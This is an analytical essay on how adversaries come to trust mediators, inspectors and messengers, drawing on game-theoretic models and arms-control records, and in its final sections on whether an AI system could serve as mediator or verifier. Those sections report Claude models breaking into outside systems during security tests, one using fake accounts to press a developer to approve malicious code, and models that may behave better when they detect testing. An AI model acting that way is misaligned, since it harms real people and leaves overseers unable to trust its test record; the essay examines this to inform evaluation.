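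Governments can set up some arrangements that a new leader can use without knowing the other side. Simon and Simon, in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington Hotline*, argue that the hotline lets leaders trust each other for the length of a crisis, even if they have no personal trust to draw on, provided they keep the line private and use it only for such emergencies.

The 1987 missile treaty did something similar for Reagan and Gorbachev's agreement. Wheeler and colleagues concede that the two leaders could not have won over the doubters in their own governments without strict inspections. Those inspections gave later leaders a way to check compliance until 2001, and the treaty lasted until 2 August 2019, when the American withdrawal took effect (National Security Archive, 2019). By then Reagan had been out of office for thirty years and Gorbachev for nearly twenty-eight.

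## Whether a mediator has to be impartial

Many diplomats and scholars think a mediator should have no stake in the terms of a deal. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state who tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina in 1982, wrote that "the honest broker must, above all, be neutral". But the political scientist Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, used game theory to argue that a government told to make a concession can believe a mediator who is on its side, and has no reason to believe one who only wants peace.

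Haig's own mission is one of Kydd's two examples. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, Haig sent an envoy to tell its leader, General Galtieri, that the British would fight. Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight", but they did. By his own account, Haig sympathised with Britain, and someone who wanted Argentina to withdraw would have given that warning whether or not it was true. In Kydd's other example, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin had more success in June 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia. Russia warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd thinks Milošević believed the warning because Russia was on his side.

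These cases illustrate the argument but hardly test it. Kydd cites another scholar who thinks that Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims by then and that the invasion threat was unimportant. The more surprising claim, that a mediator who only wants peace will fail, rests on a model. The cases provide no evidence about it because both mediators cared about the terms.

### Why a wish for peace can make advice worthless

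Suppose a government is deciding how much to demand from an opponent, who it thinks has a 40 per cent chance of being tough and a 60 per cent chance of being weak. Either type will accept a small demand, which is worth 50 points to the government. A weak opponent will also accept a large demand, worth 80 points, but a tough one will fight, and war is worth 30. On average the large demand is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 points, so the government makes it, and war follows 40 per cent of the time.

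Now add a mediator with private information about the opponent that is right nine times out of ten. If the government could see this information, it would act on it:

| The information points to | How often | Chance that the opponent is tough | Average value of a large demand | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tough opponent | 42% | 86% | 37 | Small demand (50) |
| A weak opponent | 58% | 7% | 77 | Large demand |

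War would then break out only when the opponent was tough and the information was wrong, which happens 4 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.1). The government would also gain, averaging 65.4 points instead of 60.

But a mediator who cares only about peace will not report honestly. If the government believed the mediator, it would always make a small demand on hearing "tough", and there would be no war, while "weak" would always carry some risk of war. The mediator would therefore always say "tough". The government can work this out, so it ignores the advice and makes the large demand, and the risk of war stays at 40 per cent.

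A mediator who shares the government's payoffs has no reason to lie. When the information points to a weak opponent, this mediator wants the large demand too, because 77 is more than 50. The government can therefore believe a warning that the opponent is tough, and the risk falls to 4 per cent.

The mediator can also dread war more than the government does. In this example, a mediator who values the government's points as much as the government does will stay honest unless a war counts as an extra loss of more than 385 points. Kydd's model also limits how biased a useful mediator can be. A mediator who is "more royalist than the king" might hide that the opponent is tough, to stop the government from conceding anything.

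The example follows the same logic as Kydd's model, but the model is more general. The opponent's cost of fighting can lie anywhere in a range, and the government can offer anything from the status quo to a full concession. Advice therefore raises or lowers the offer instead of switching it between two demands. When advice can change the offer, a report that the opponent is weak still leads to a smaller offer and a higher risk of war, so a mediator who only wants peace is still tempted to lie.

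Honest advice does not always make war less likely, though. If the government in the example had thought the chance of a tough opponent was 70 per cent, it would have made the small demand without advice, and there would have been no war. An honest mediator would sometimes persuade it to make the large demand, raising the risk of war from zero to 7 per cent. Kydd's model has a similar range of cases, although he says mediation reduces conflict. The friendly mediator does reliably help the government it advises.

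### What changes if lying has a cost

In the model, the mediator speaks once, faces no penalty for lying and knows something the government cannot check. Changing any of these assumptions can make a mediator who only wants peace credible.

In the example, the mediator is tempted to lie only when the information points to a weak opponent. The lie then removes a 7 per cent chance of war, so a penalty greater than about 7 per cent of the harm the mediator thinks a war would do is enough to keep the mediator honest. A bad conscience might be enough in a quarrel over fishing rights. If the war could kill a hundred thousand people, few penalties would be large enough, and many decent people would think the lie justified.

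Repeated missions create a penalty for lying if a mediator who is caught loses their reputation. But a false warning that the opponent is tough is hard to detect. When the government makes the small demand and the opponent accepts it, nobody finds out whether the opponent would have accepted the large one. Only a pattern of warnings would reveal the lying. An honest mediator in the example says "tough" 42 per cent of the time, so five such warnings in a row would happen by chance a little over 1 per cent of the time, but real mediators seldom have five comparable missions.

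A mediator's motives matter much less when a government can check the evidence for itself, which is possible only for some facts. Argentina could find out that a British fleet was sailing south, but Haig had no way to prove that London would order it to attack.

The mediator also needs a source of information other than the opponent, because a government that bluffs its enemy will bluff the mediator too. Intelligence agencies and long acquaintance with a country can help, but people who know a country well often come to sympathise with it. Haig could judge British resolve because he had worked with British officials for years, and Kydd thinks the same history made him useless to the Argentines.

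### Vouching for an enemy

Mediators also reassure each side that the other will keep its word. Kydd (2006), circulated earlier as *The Honest Broker* (2005), models this task and finds that bias does harm.

Each of two sides can keep an agreement or cheat. A trustworthy side prefers to keep it as long as the other does, while an untrustworthy one gains more by cheating. A mediator knows something about each side's past behaviour and tells each privately whether to trust the other. A mediator who only wants cooperation will vouch for both sides, and a biased one will vouch for the favoured side even when expecting it to cheat. In a single round, neither kind of mediator is believable to both sides.

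A mediator whom both sides can believe would rather have no agreement than one that either side breaks. Suppose the mediator gains 1 point if both sides keep the agreement, loses 2 if one cheats and gets 0 if there is no deal. One side is reliable but will sign only if the mediator vouches for the other, which will keep its word with probability q. Vouching is worth q − 2(1 − q) to the mediator, which is positive only if q is above two-thirds, so below that the mediator gives a warning. Without the loss of 2, vouching would be worth q, and the mediator would vouch for any side that had some chance of keeping its word.

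Kydd argues that a mediator in peace talks has such preferences if he or she wants a compromise, because cheating makes a one-sided victory more likely. The mediator must also not fear war so much that any lie to avoid it seems worthwhile. Mediating repeatedly can make up for a mild bias if the parties stop hiring a mediator who vouches for someone who then cheats. Reputation should work better here than it does for advice to concede, because everyone can see a betrayal.

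Kydd doubts that this discipline had much effect on Bill Clinton at Camp David in 2000, because success would have brought him an enormous reward and he was unlikely to have a comparable mission later. Scandinavian countries that specialise in mediation have more reason to protect their reputations. Kydd also cites a study of 364 mediation efforts since 1945, in which mediators did better when they came from the same bloc as the parties and had a continuing relationship with them.

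The two models seem to contradict each other because they define mediators differently. In the 2003 model, mediators either shared one side's preferences or had no preferences about the terms. Kydd later allowed for mediators who want a settlement somewhere in the middle. Such a mediator can apply the same standard to both sides and still care a lot about the result. Robert Rauchhaus called these mediators neutral and found that they could be believed about an opponent's resolve as well.

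In all these models, wanting peace on any terms destroys a mediator's credibility. This is an argument against indifference to the terms, and a much weaker one against impartiality. It also depends on Kydd's stated assumption that mediators have no commitment to honesty for its own sake. If the parties had good evidence that a particular mediator would not lie, the problem would largely disappear.

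### How a mediator helps by withholding information

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) describes a different role for an unbiased mediator. The mediator knows only what the two sides disclose in private, and helps by withholding some of it.

Suppose two sides dispute 100 points, and a war would destroy 20 of them. Each side knows whether it is strong or weak, and the other side thinks the chance that it is strong is 40 per cent. A strong side that fights a weak one ends up with 60 points and leaves it 20. Evenly matched sides get 40 each. A strong side would therefore accept half of the 100 points from a strong opponent but would rather fight a weak one for 60. With these numbers, the paper's formulas give the following best plan for the mediator:

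| What the two sides report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 60–40 three times in four, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 three times in eight, and otherwise quits, after which they fight |

A strong side that receives the 50–50 proposal can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. Both are equally likely, so fighting is worth 50 on average (half of 60 plus half of 40), and the strong side has no reason to refuse. The risk that the mediator will quit stops weak sides from pretending to be strong, because a bluffer could end up in a war it would lose badly. With these odds, a weak side averages 47 points whether it tells the truth or bluffs.

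The risk of war under this plan is 10 per cent, compared with at least 40 per cent if neither side disclosed anything and about 13 per cent if both told the truth in direct talks. In this example, the mediator therefore adds only a little to honest direct talks. An arbitrator with the power to enforce a settlement would do no better than the mediator, which Hörner and colleagues consider their most surprising result. They also mention work by Fey and Ramsay, who found that mediation had no advantage over direct talks in a model where the sides hid how much a war would cost them, not how likely they were to win it.

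Both sides have to be confident that the mediator will keep their secrets. The plan could not work with a go-between like Norway's Johan Jørgen Holst, who sent the Israelis his minutes of a conversation with Yasser Arafat.

The mediator must also actually quit, which is a harder requirement. When both sides are strong, they would both accept 50–50, and the mediator knows it. Walking out five times in eight means allowing a war that one more proposal would prevent. But if the parties expected the mediator to relent, weak sides would start claiming to be strong. Hörner and colleagues concede that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks. Kydd had already objected that the mediator in earlier models of this kind "is really an automaton", whereas a real one wants to prevent conflict.

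### The record of biased and neutral mediators

Researchers have compared biased and impartial mediators mostly in civil wars. Svensson (2007), in *Bargaining, Bias and Peace Brokers*, found that mediators who leaned towards the government made an agreement more likely, while those who leaned towards the rebels had no effect. If bias in itself made a mediator believable, mediators biased towards either side should have helped.

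The explanation may have more to do with guarantees than with information. An agreement can leave one side more exposed than before, and a powerful friend among the mediators can promise to protect that side. In *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, Menninga (2024) tested a related idea on mediation efforts between 1989 and 2005, almost half of which had more than one mediator. Teams that included a friend of each side were more likely to get an agreement, but only if the team was small. This balance also affected whether the agreement stopped the violence, though not in the way Menninga expected. Cuba and Norway later formed a small team of this kind in Colombia.

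Kydd finds more direct support in Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988. States that challenged the status quo did worse when they were allied with the mediator, as the model predicts if mediators persuade their friends to yield. But many of these mediators were great powers, and Kydd admits that they may have used threats and rewards instead of advice.

Biased mediators may also produce different agreements from neutral ones. In *Who Brings Which Peace?*, Svensson (2009) argues that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end, so they hurry the parties into weaker agreements, while biased mediators insist on terms that protect their own side. Svensson concluded that neutral mediators did not produce agreements with provisions such as political or territorial power-sharing. A critical essay in E-International Relations objects that research of this kind judges mediators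 almost entirely by the agreements they produce. Considering only short-term results also favours mediators who use pressure, because they get signatures faster.

Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues by contrast that biased mediators are relatively ineffective and that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are the least likely to become involved. The evidence for the first claim is qualitative, so it does not refute Svensson's statistical result, but the second claim is a problem for every study of this kind.

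Mediators and parties don't choose each other at random. Svensson reports that parties to civil conflicts accept mediation only in the most damaging ones. If biased and neutral mediators also take on different kinds of conflict, comparing their success rates can mislead. Suppose easy conflicts end in agreement 60 per cent of the time and hard ones 20 per cent, whoever mediates. If three-quarters of the biased mediators' conflicts are easy but only a quarter of the neutral mediators' are, the biased mediators will succeed 50 per cent of the time and the neutral ones 30 per cent, even though bias made no difference.

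The parties' power to refuse a mediator also distorts the data on actual mediations. In the model in *Biased Mediation*, the parties accept a biased mediator only if the bias is not too strong, and the biased mediators they accept do as well as unbiased ones. The data would then make bias seem harmless, because the parties would have rejected the mediators whose bias would have done harm.

These studies are reasonable evidence that a mediator can lean towards one side and still help to end a war, but much weaker evidence that the leaning itself helped.

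### Why inspectors are different

Kydd's argument is about claims that the listener cannot check. "They will fight" is a prediction about a decision that the other government may not have made yet. An inspector usually reports something that other people can examine, such as the length of a missile or the amount of plutonium in a store. If inspectors hid a violation to keep the peace, a second laboratory or a government's own satellites might expose them. A government can therefore use an inspector's measurements even if the inspector is not on its side.

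Partisan inspectors would also be a poor substitute for impartial ones, because an inspector's finding is meant to settle a question for both sides. In mediation, each side can get separate advice and needs to believe only its own adviser. A finding that went against the inspector's known sympathies would be very persuasive, but neither side could count on getting one.

The difference is smaller when inspectors have to give a judgement, especially when they report finding nothing. The 2003 model helps explain why Dick Cheney could dismiss Mohamed ElBaradei's report on Iraq, since an official who wanted to prevent a war might have said the same thing whether or not it was true. ElBaradei's agency could prove that the Niger letters were false, but not that Iraq was hiding nothing.

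## What the cases share and where they differ

No inspector, messenger or mediator had every source of trust, and the sources they had varied widely. The marks below are judgements about each arrangement while it was working. "Strong" means that an adversary could rely on that source, and "weak" means that it existed but had obvious gaps.

| Case | Track record | Reciprocity | Limited mandate | Confidentiality | Accountability | Consent | No stake |
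|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet consultative commission | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong | Absent |
| Inspectors at missile plants | Weak | Strong | Strong | Absent | Weak | Strong | Absent |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Weak | Absent | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| UNSCOM in Iraq | Weak | Absent | Weak | Weak | Weak | Absent | Absent |
| UNMOVIC in Iraq | Weak | Absent | Weak | Strong | Strong | Absent | Weak |
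| Red Cross prison visits | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Switzerland between the US and Iran | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Norway | Weak | Absent | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Oman and Qatar | Strong | Absent | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong | Absent |
| Kissinger and Dobrynin | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong | Absent |

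Consent was the most common source of trust. Iraq formally accepted the ceasefire terms in 1991, just after losing a war, and let inspectors return in 2002, when it faced another, so its consent seems better described as absent than as weak.

Few of the third parties were disinterested. Only the Red Cross is rated "strong" for having no stake. Russia would dispute that rating because governments that arm Ukraine help fund the Red Cross, but those governments have no seat on its Assembly. At the nuclear agency, by contrast, governments with a stake vote on what to do about the inspectors' findings.

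The agency's "strong" rating for accountability is also disputable, since Iran's enemies sit on its Board. Still, the Board and the General Conference can replace the Director General, while nobody outside the Red Cross can replace its leaders. Accountability to a group of governments probably reassures a state only if it expects to win some of the votes.

The Americans and Soviets began with no record of inspecting each other. They built one in steps, accepting inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The nuclear agency's checks likewise started with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear plants.

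The marks can't be added up to predict success. Norway helped to produce agreements in Oslo and Colombia with only one "strong" (though its mandate in Colombia, taken alone, would count as strong). UNMOVIC improved on UNSCOM in three columns, but Iraq still kept it out until the United States threatened to invade.

### How often rivals have used neutral inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union were not unusual in inspecting each other. Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a database of arms control agreements dating back to 1817. In April 2026, about 60 specialists and students spent two days searching it for lessons about governing AI.

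*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties supplied the inspectors in 95 per cent of cases. In multilateral treaties, an institution supplied them in 47.4 per cent.

*Who Watches?*, by another team (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), used the same 99 mechanisms but counted 31 agreements. It found that the parties did the inspecting in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. For the other 38, its percentages work out at 20 inspected by the parties, 10 by a body the treaty created and 8 by an existing outside body. In total, states relied on each other's inspectors in 78 of the 99 mechanisms.

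When two rivals agreed to inspections, they nearly always used their own inspectors. Neutral inspectors became common mainly in larger treaties, partly because mutual inspection becomes impractical with many members. If ten states all inspect one another, there are 90 pairings of inspector and host. With 190 states, there are nearly 36,000. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

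Chennery and colleagues also think an institution's credibility matters. They point out that institutions handle 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, which a state can request when it suspects another of cheating. But most of these mechanisms are in multilateral treaties, which are more likely to use institutional inspectors anyway. Thirteen mechanisms are too few to tell which explanation is right.

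The Uppsala figures count treaty provisions, not visits. A count of visits would probably make neutral inspectors look much more important, because New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year, while the nuclear agency carries out nearly 3,000 verifications. Many of the bilateral provisions also come from a few treaties between Washington and Moscow, so they represent far fewer than 58 separate decisions to do without a neutral inspector.

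Sorting treaties into bilateral and multilateral also doesn't separate rivals from friends, because the multilateral Non-Proliferation Treaty includes the United States, Iraq and Iran. A count of treaties leaves out talks that collapsed over inspections, as those on a comprehensive test ban did in 1963.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, found that nearly 40 per cent of 128 agreements had no oversight. Their other categories are less reliable. They define verified compliance as the work of an independent body, but their examples include the 1987 missile treaty and START, under which the two countries inspected each other.

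A fourth study, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how thorough their verification was. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the 1987 missile treaty at 53.74. The team attributes these high scores to symmetry, since each side had an equal incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks. The scores depend on weights the team chose, which favour treaties with many inspection provisions and deep access.

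The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came fourth, with 48.82, and fits the explanation less well. Iran had no right to inspect anyone, but it accepted inspections in return for relief from sanctions, so a state may sometimes accept other benefits in place of reciprocity.

### How trust ended

In Iraq, the United States secretly used UNSCOM for its own spying. Accountability failed first, because nobody at UNSCOM could check what the Americans had built or kept. Without accountability, the mandate's limits and the promises of confidentiality gave Iraq little protection.

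Nobody has shown that the nuclear agency did anything similar in Iran. Iran's complaint is partly about how others used the agency's findings. Iranian officials said the Board's June 2025 resolution gave Israel and the United States a pretext to attack, according to Courthouse News, an American legal news service. The Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA* puts more weight on the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, which it calls the final straw.

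Both complaints could be valid even if all the inspectors' measurements were correct, although Iran's president also accused the agency of false reporting. *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, distinguishes the agency's technical staff from the governments on its Board. It accepts that the charge of politicisation may have some merit against the Board but finds it unconvincing against the agency's report.

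Grossi's conduct in Ukraine supports that distinction. He has avoided directly blaming Russia for safety violations at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, to Ukraine's exasperation, so his reluctance to name an attacker was not special treatment for Israel or the United States. The member states were less consistent. In September 2023 the agency's General Conference passed a resolution criticizing Russian military activity at Ukrainian nuclear sites, but two years later Iran withdrew its own draft resolution under American pressure.

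In Iran, the limited mandate failed because it bound the inspectors and not the governments that read their reports. RUSI suggests giving nuclear sites under safeguards special protection in international law, but notes that this would rule out force against an imminent threat. Inspectors also have no control over the "persistent, explicit, and public threats" from the American president that Iran was blaming for the deadlock by November 2026, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

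Switzerland lost Russia's consent because Moscow no longer believed it was disinterested. In Moscow's view, Switzerland had taken a side and so "lost the status of a neutral state", as DW's *Moscow* (2022) reported. Russia did not accuse Swiss diplomats of altering or leaking messages, which may be why it could leave them in charge of its interests in Georgia.

In the case of New START, the order of events suggests that public accusations did not end the private talks. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that the treaty's confidential commission had not met since October 2021. The United States did not formally accuse Russia of a violation until January 2023, when Russia was already refusing inspections.

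By then reciprocity had already failed, because Russia no longer cared enough about inspecting American bases. By contrast, the older US–Soviet commission reached an agreement in June 1985 despite a series of public accusations. Publicity probably makes disputes harder to settle, but private talks can continue as long as both governments want something from them.

### Inspectors, messengers and mediators

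States seem to trust inspectors largely because they can check the inspectors' work and refuse to let them in. The Soviets, for example, accepted X-rays at Votkinsk only after settling how the Americans would use the machine. South Africa is a counterexample, because it wanted to be believed and restricting inspectors would have made that harder. The power to refuse matters most to a state that fears what inspectors might learn.

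Iran is a harder test. It could and did measure its own uranium and reject individual inspectors, but this did not protect it from air attack. Checking an inspector's work guards against a false report but doesn't help when an enemy reads an accurate one.

By contrast, governments trust messengers because they add nothing to the messages they carry. Tim Guldimann, the Swiss ambassador to Iran, departed from this in 2003 when he vouched for Iran's offer. The United States still kept Switzerland as its protecting power, so a channel can survive one such lapse.

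Mediators are easier to trust if they have something to lose. The model of biased advice explains why a mediator who only wants peace may be hard to believe. But Norway had plenty to lose in Oslo, and it pressed the PLO because Israel could more easily walk out of the talks.

It therefore matters who can punish the mediator for breaking its word. Cuba's refusal to hand over the ELN's negotiators in 2019 is a better example of a useful stake, because breaking its promise would have given other armed groups good reason to avoid talks in Havana.

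### What is missing from the record

Ten arrangements are too few to separate the effects of seven sources of trust, especially when three of the ten involve the same two governments. The known cases of private diplomacy probably also overrepresent successes, because officials have much more reason to tell a newspaper about a message that helped to prevent a war than about one that arrived too late.

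Even a channel in current use is hard to judge. In March 2026 the Swiss foreign ministry described its line between Washington and Tehran as active, but Daniel Moeckli of ETH Zurich told Swissinfo that outsiders could not know how much the two governments were using it. Historians have had to wait decades for the papers on Oslo and for Kissinger's notes.

Inspectors' failures are often more public, as in Iraq, but that record is incomplete too. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest systems for checking nuclear treaties, while some of their weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. The strongest systems could also have missed violations that nobody has discovered.

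Trust is also hard to tell from need. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) says that requesting or accepting a protecting power is "always indicative of trust". By that reasoning, Russia trusted Switzerland in Georgia and distrusted it in Ukraine at the same time, but it may have just needed the Swiss in one place and not the other.

Adversaries must also share a need before a third party can help. As War on the Rocks, an American defence website, wrote in August 2026, "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

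These cases show little trust by Keating and Ruzicka's test, which looks for states giving up their insurance against betrayal. The Americans and Soviets kept their satellites the whole time their inspectors were at each other's factory gates. A less demanding test is whether governments keep choosing the same intermediary. Governments can change their protecting power when they want to, as Iran did when it replaced Algeria with Pakistan as its representative in Washington. The United States has kept Switzerland as its representative in Tehran since 1980, and Iran still accepts it, which suggests that both trust the Swiss with this job or have found nobody better.

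## Whether an AI system could earn a record and a reputation

Switzerland has carried American messages in Tehran for 46 years, but outsiders know of only a few of them. Testers could give an AI system a larger and better documented record in a week. It would be a record of tests, though, and a government would have to decide how well they predict the system's behavior in a real dispute.

### What a clean record proves

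Suppose a system fails in each case with probability p, independently of the other cases. The chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after n clean cases, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That limit is 1 per cent after 300 clean cases and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. One failure in 300 cases raises the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

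Human mediators never have records this long. By the same standard, a mediator with ten missions and no failures might still fail up to 26 per cent of the time. Governments that trust such a person must rely mostly on other things, such as the mediator's character, employer or future career.

The limit also assumes that checkers notice every failure. If they catch only half, 300 apparently clean cases are compatible with a failure rate of 2 per cent. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the AI company Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Staff found a fourth incident in August while collecting files for METR, an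 organisation that evaluates AI systems. A wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious.

### Why the record might not carry over to a treaty dispute

The 3/n limit applies only to cases like the ones tested. A system might handle 3,000 refund disputes without facing a question that could affect whether a war starts. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a similar problem in how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Its conduct now, while other countries can constrain it, might reveal little about what it would do once they could not.

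There is some evidence that AI systems have this problem too. Developers use alignment training to make a model behave as they intend. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that is honest in consumer disputes might therefore be less honest in a dispute about missiles.

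The parties to a treaty dispute may also try to fool the system. A cheating government would look for weak points that ordinary test cases aren't designed to expose. Suppose the system wrongly accepts one misleading declaration in 1,000. A government with its own copy could try 3,000 versions of a false declaration and have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked. It could then submit that version, so the failure rate in ordinary cases would matter little.

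Donald Trump proposed in September 2025 that an AI system should verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* warns that states could feed such a system false information. The article also notes that 74 of the 113 states that submitted annual reports kept them restricted. A system trained on the public reports would learn mostly about the more open states, and might flag them more often simply because it had more data on them.

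### Models that may notice the test

A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and disagreed with the company mainly because this awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment tests.

In a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a later model, Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)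 reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was because training had improved or because the models had noticed the test. Better training would probably help in a real dispute, but if the models had only become better at detecting tests, their record would be misleading. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the industry's alignment benchmarks, because it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

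METR's later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Misalignment here means models acting on aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, so their conclusion was somewhat more reassuring about the present than about the future. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it made no redactions.

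### Consistency on easy questions

Even an honest system has to give the right answer every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but on average they had only an 85.8 per cent chance of getting all four variants in a group right four times each.

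If errors were random, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would get all 16 answers right about 61 per cent of the time. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries at that variant, and 11 wrong answers on the other three variants combined. A government trying to fool the system would look for questions like that one. Checking the answers with a second company's model would help less than one might expect, since it may well fail on the same question.

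These results probably understate how well the models would do in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Individuals working without tools got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, less than the best models scored on a single try.

About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Such errors would matter more for a system that reads photographs of a missile plant than for one that compares a state's nuclear accounts. The nine best models were consistently right on 83 to 97 per cent of the text-only groups, compared with 64 to 89 per cent of those with images. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar puzzle or accepted a false premise and missed a detail that had changed. It could make the same mistake with a treaty clause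 that differs from an older one by a few words.

### Tests that no human mediator could take

An AI system can take tests that would be impossible for a diplomat. Testers can give it the same dispute twice with the countries' names swapped and see whether its advice changes. They can also tell it one side's secret and have the other side try a thousand times, in different ways, to extract it. Nobody could have tested Norway's impartiality like this, because the Oslo channel could not be rerun with Israel and the PLO in each other's places.

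Researchers already simulate mediation using invented disputes. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents play the disputants and the mediator, with up to five rounds of bargaining, and legal experts help evaluate the results. Past disputes are harder to use as tests because a model's training data probably includes the outcomes of the famous ones. Two governments could avoid this problem by drawing test cases from their unpublished files.

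Such tests suit inspectors better than mediators. An inspection case can have a known answer, such as how much uranium a plant made. Nobody knows whether a different proposal would have saved Sri Lanka's ceasefire, so experts can only judge whether a mediator's advice looks sensible.

Each side can also keep a frozen copy of the system and rerun it on the same evidence, much as a state keeps duplicates of the nuclear agency's samples. If the settings remove random variation, both copies should give the same answer. Matching answers would be good evidence that nobody had tampered with the result, but not that the result was correct, since two copies of the same model will make the same mistake. A state could also use its copy to test whether a false declaration would be caught before submitting it.

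Rerunning a model doesn't necessarily reveal how it reached its answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, states are unlikely to accept "black box" judgements of their compliance. The Review suggests treating an AI system's outputs as leads for human analysts, with an explanation and a chance for the state to reply.

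### What AI has mediated so far

The best-known experiment tested a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine with more than 5,000 participants in Britain (Tessler and colleagues, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). People in small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted a statement for the group, collected criticisms and revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But participants only had to agree on a text and didn't have to give anything up.

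*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) came closer to a real conflict. Hale and Gratch paid 164 Americans to play an online seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey. An AI played the buyer, who wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. Some disputes had no mediator, and in the rest the mediator was either another AI or a person recruited online who had no professional training.

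| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58% |
| None | 59 | 54% |

The differences in this table could easily be due to chance. The experiment would have needed about 340 disputes in each group to reliably detect a gap as small as the one between the AI and human mediators. However, the AI suggested trade-offs at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. It also seemed better at finding deals that suited both sides when their priorities differed, although that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

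Sellers' messages became less negative after the AI intervened, but not after a person did. This finding is weaker than it looks because another AI scored the emotions, and its scores agreed with people's moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear and sadness.

Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about every issue. Hostile governments would be reluctant to tell a mediator that, and might lie about it.

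In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. The AI drafts the decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it before it is issued. The parties have real stakes in the outcome, but they also have a contract, a court that can enforce the result and a person who takes responsibility for it.

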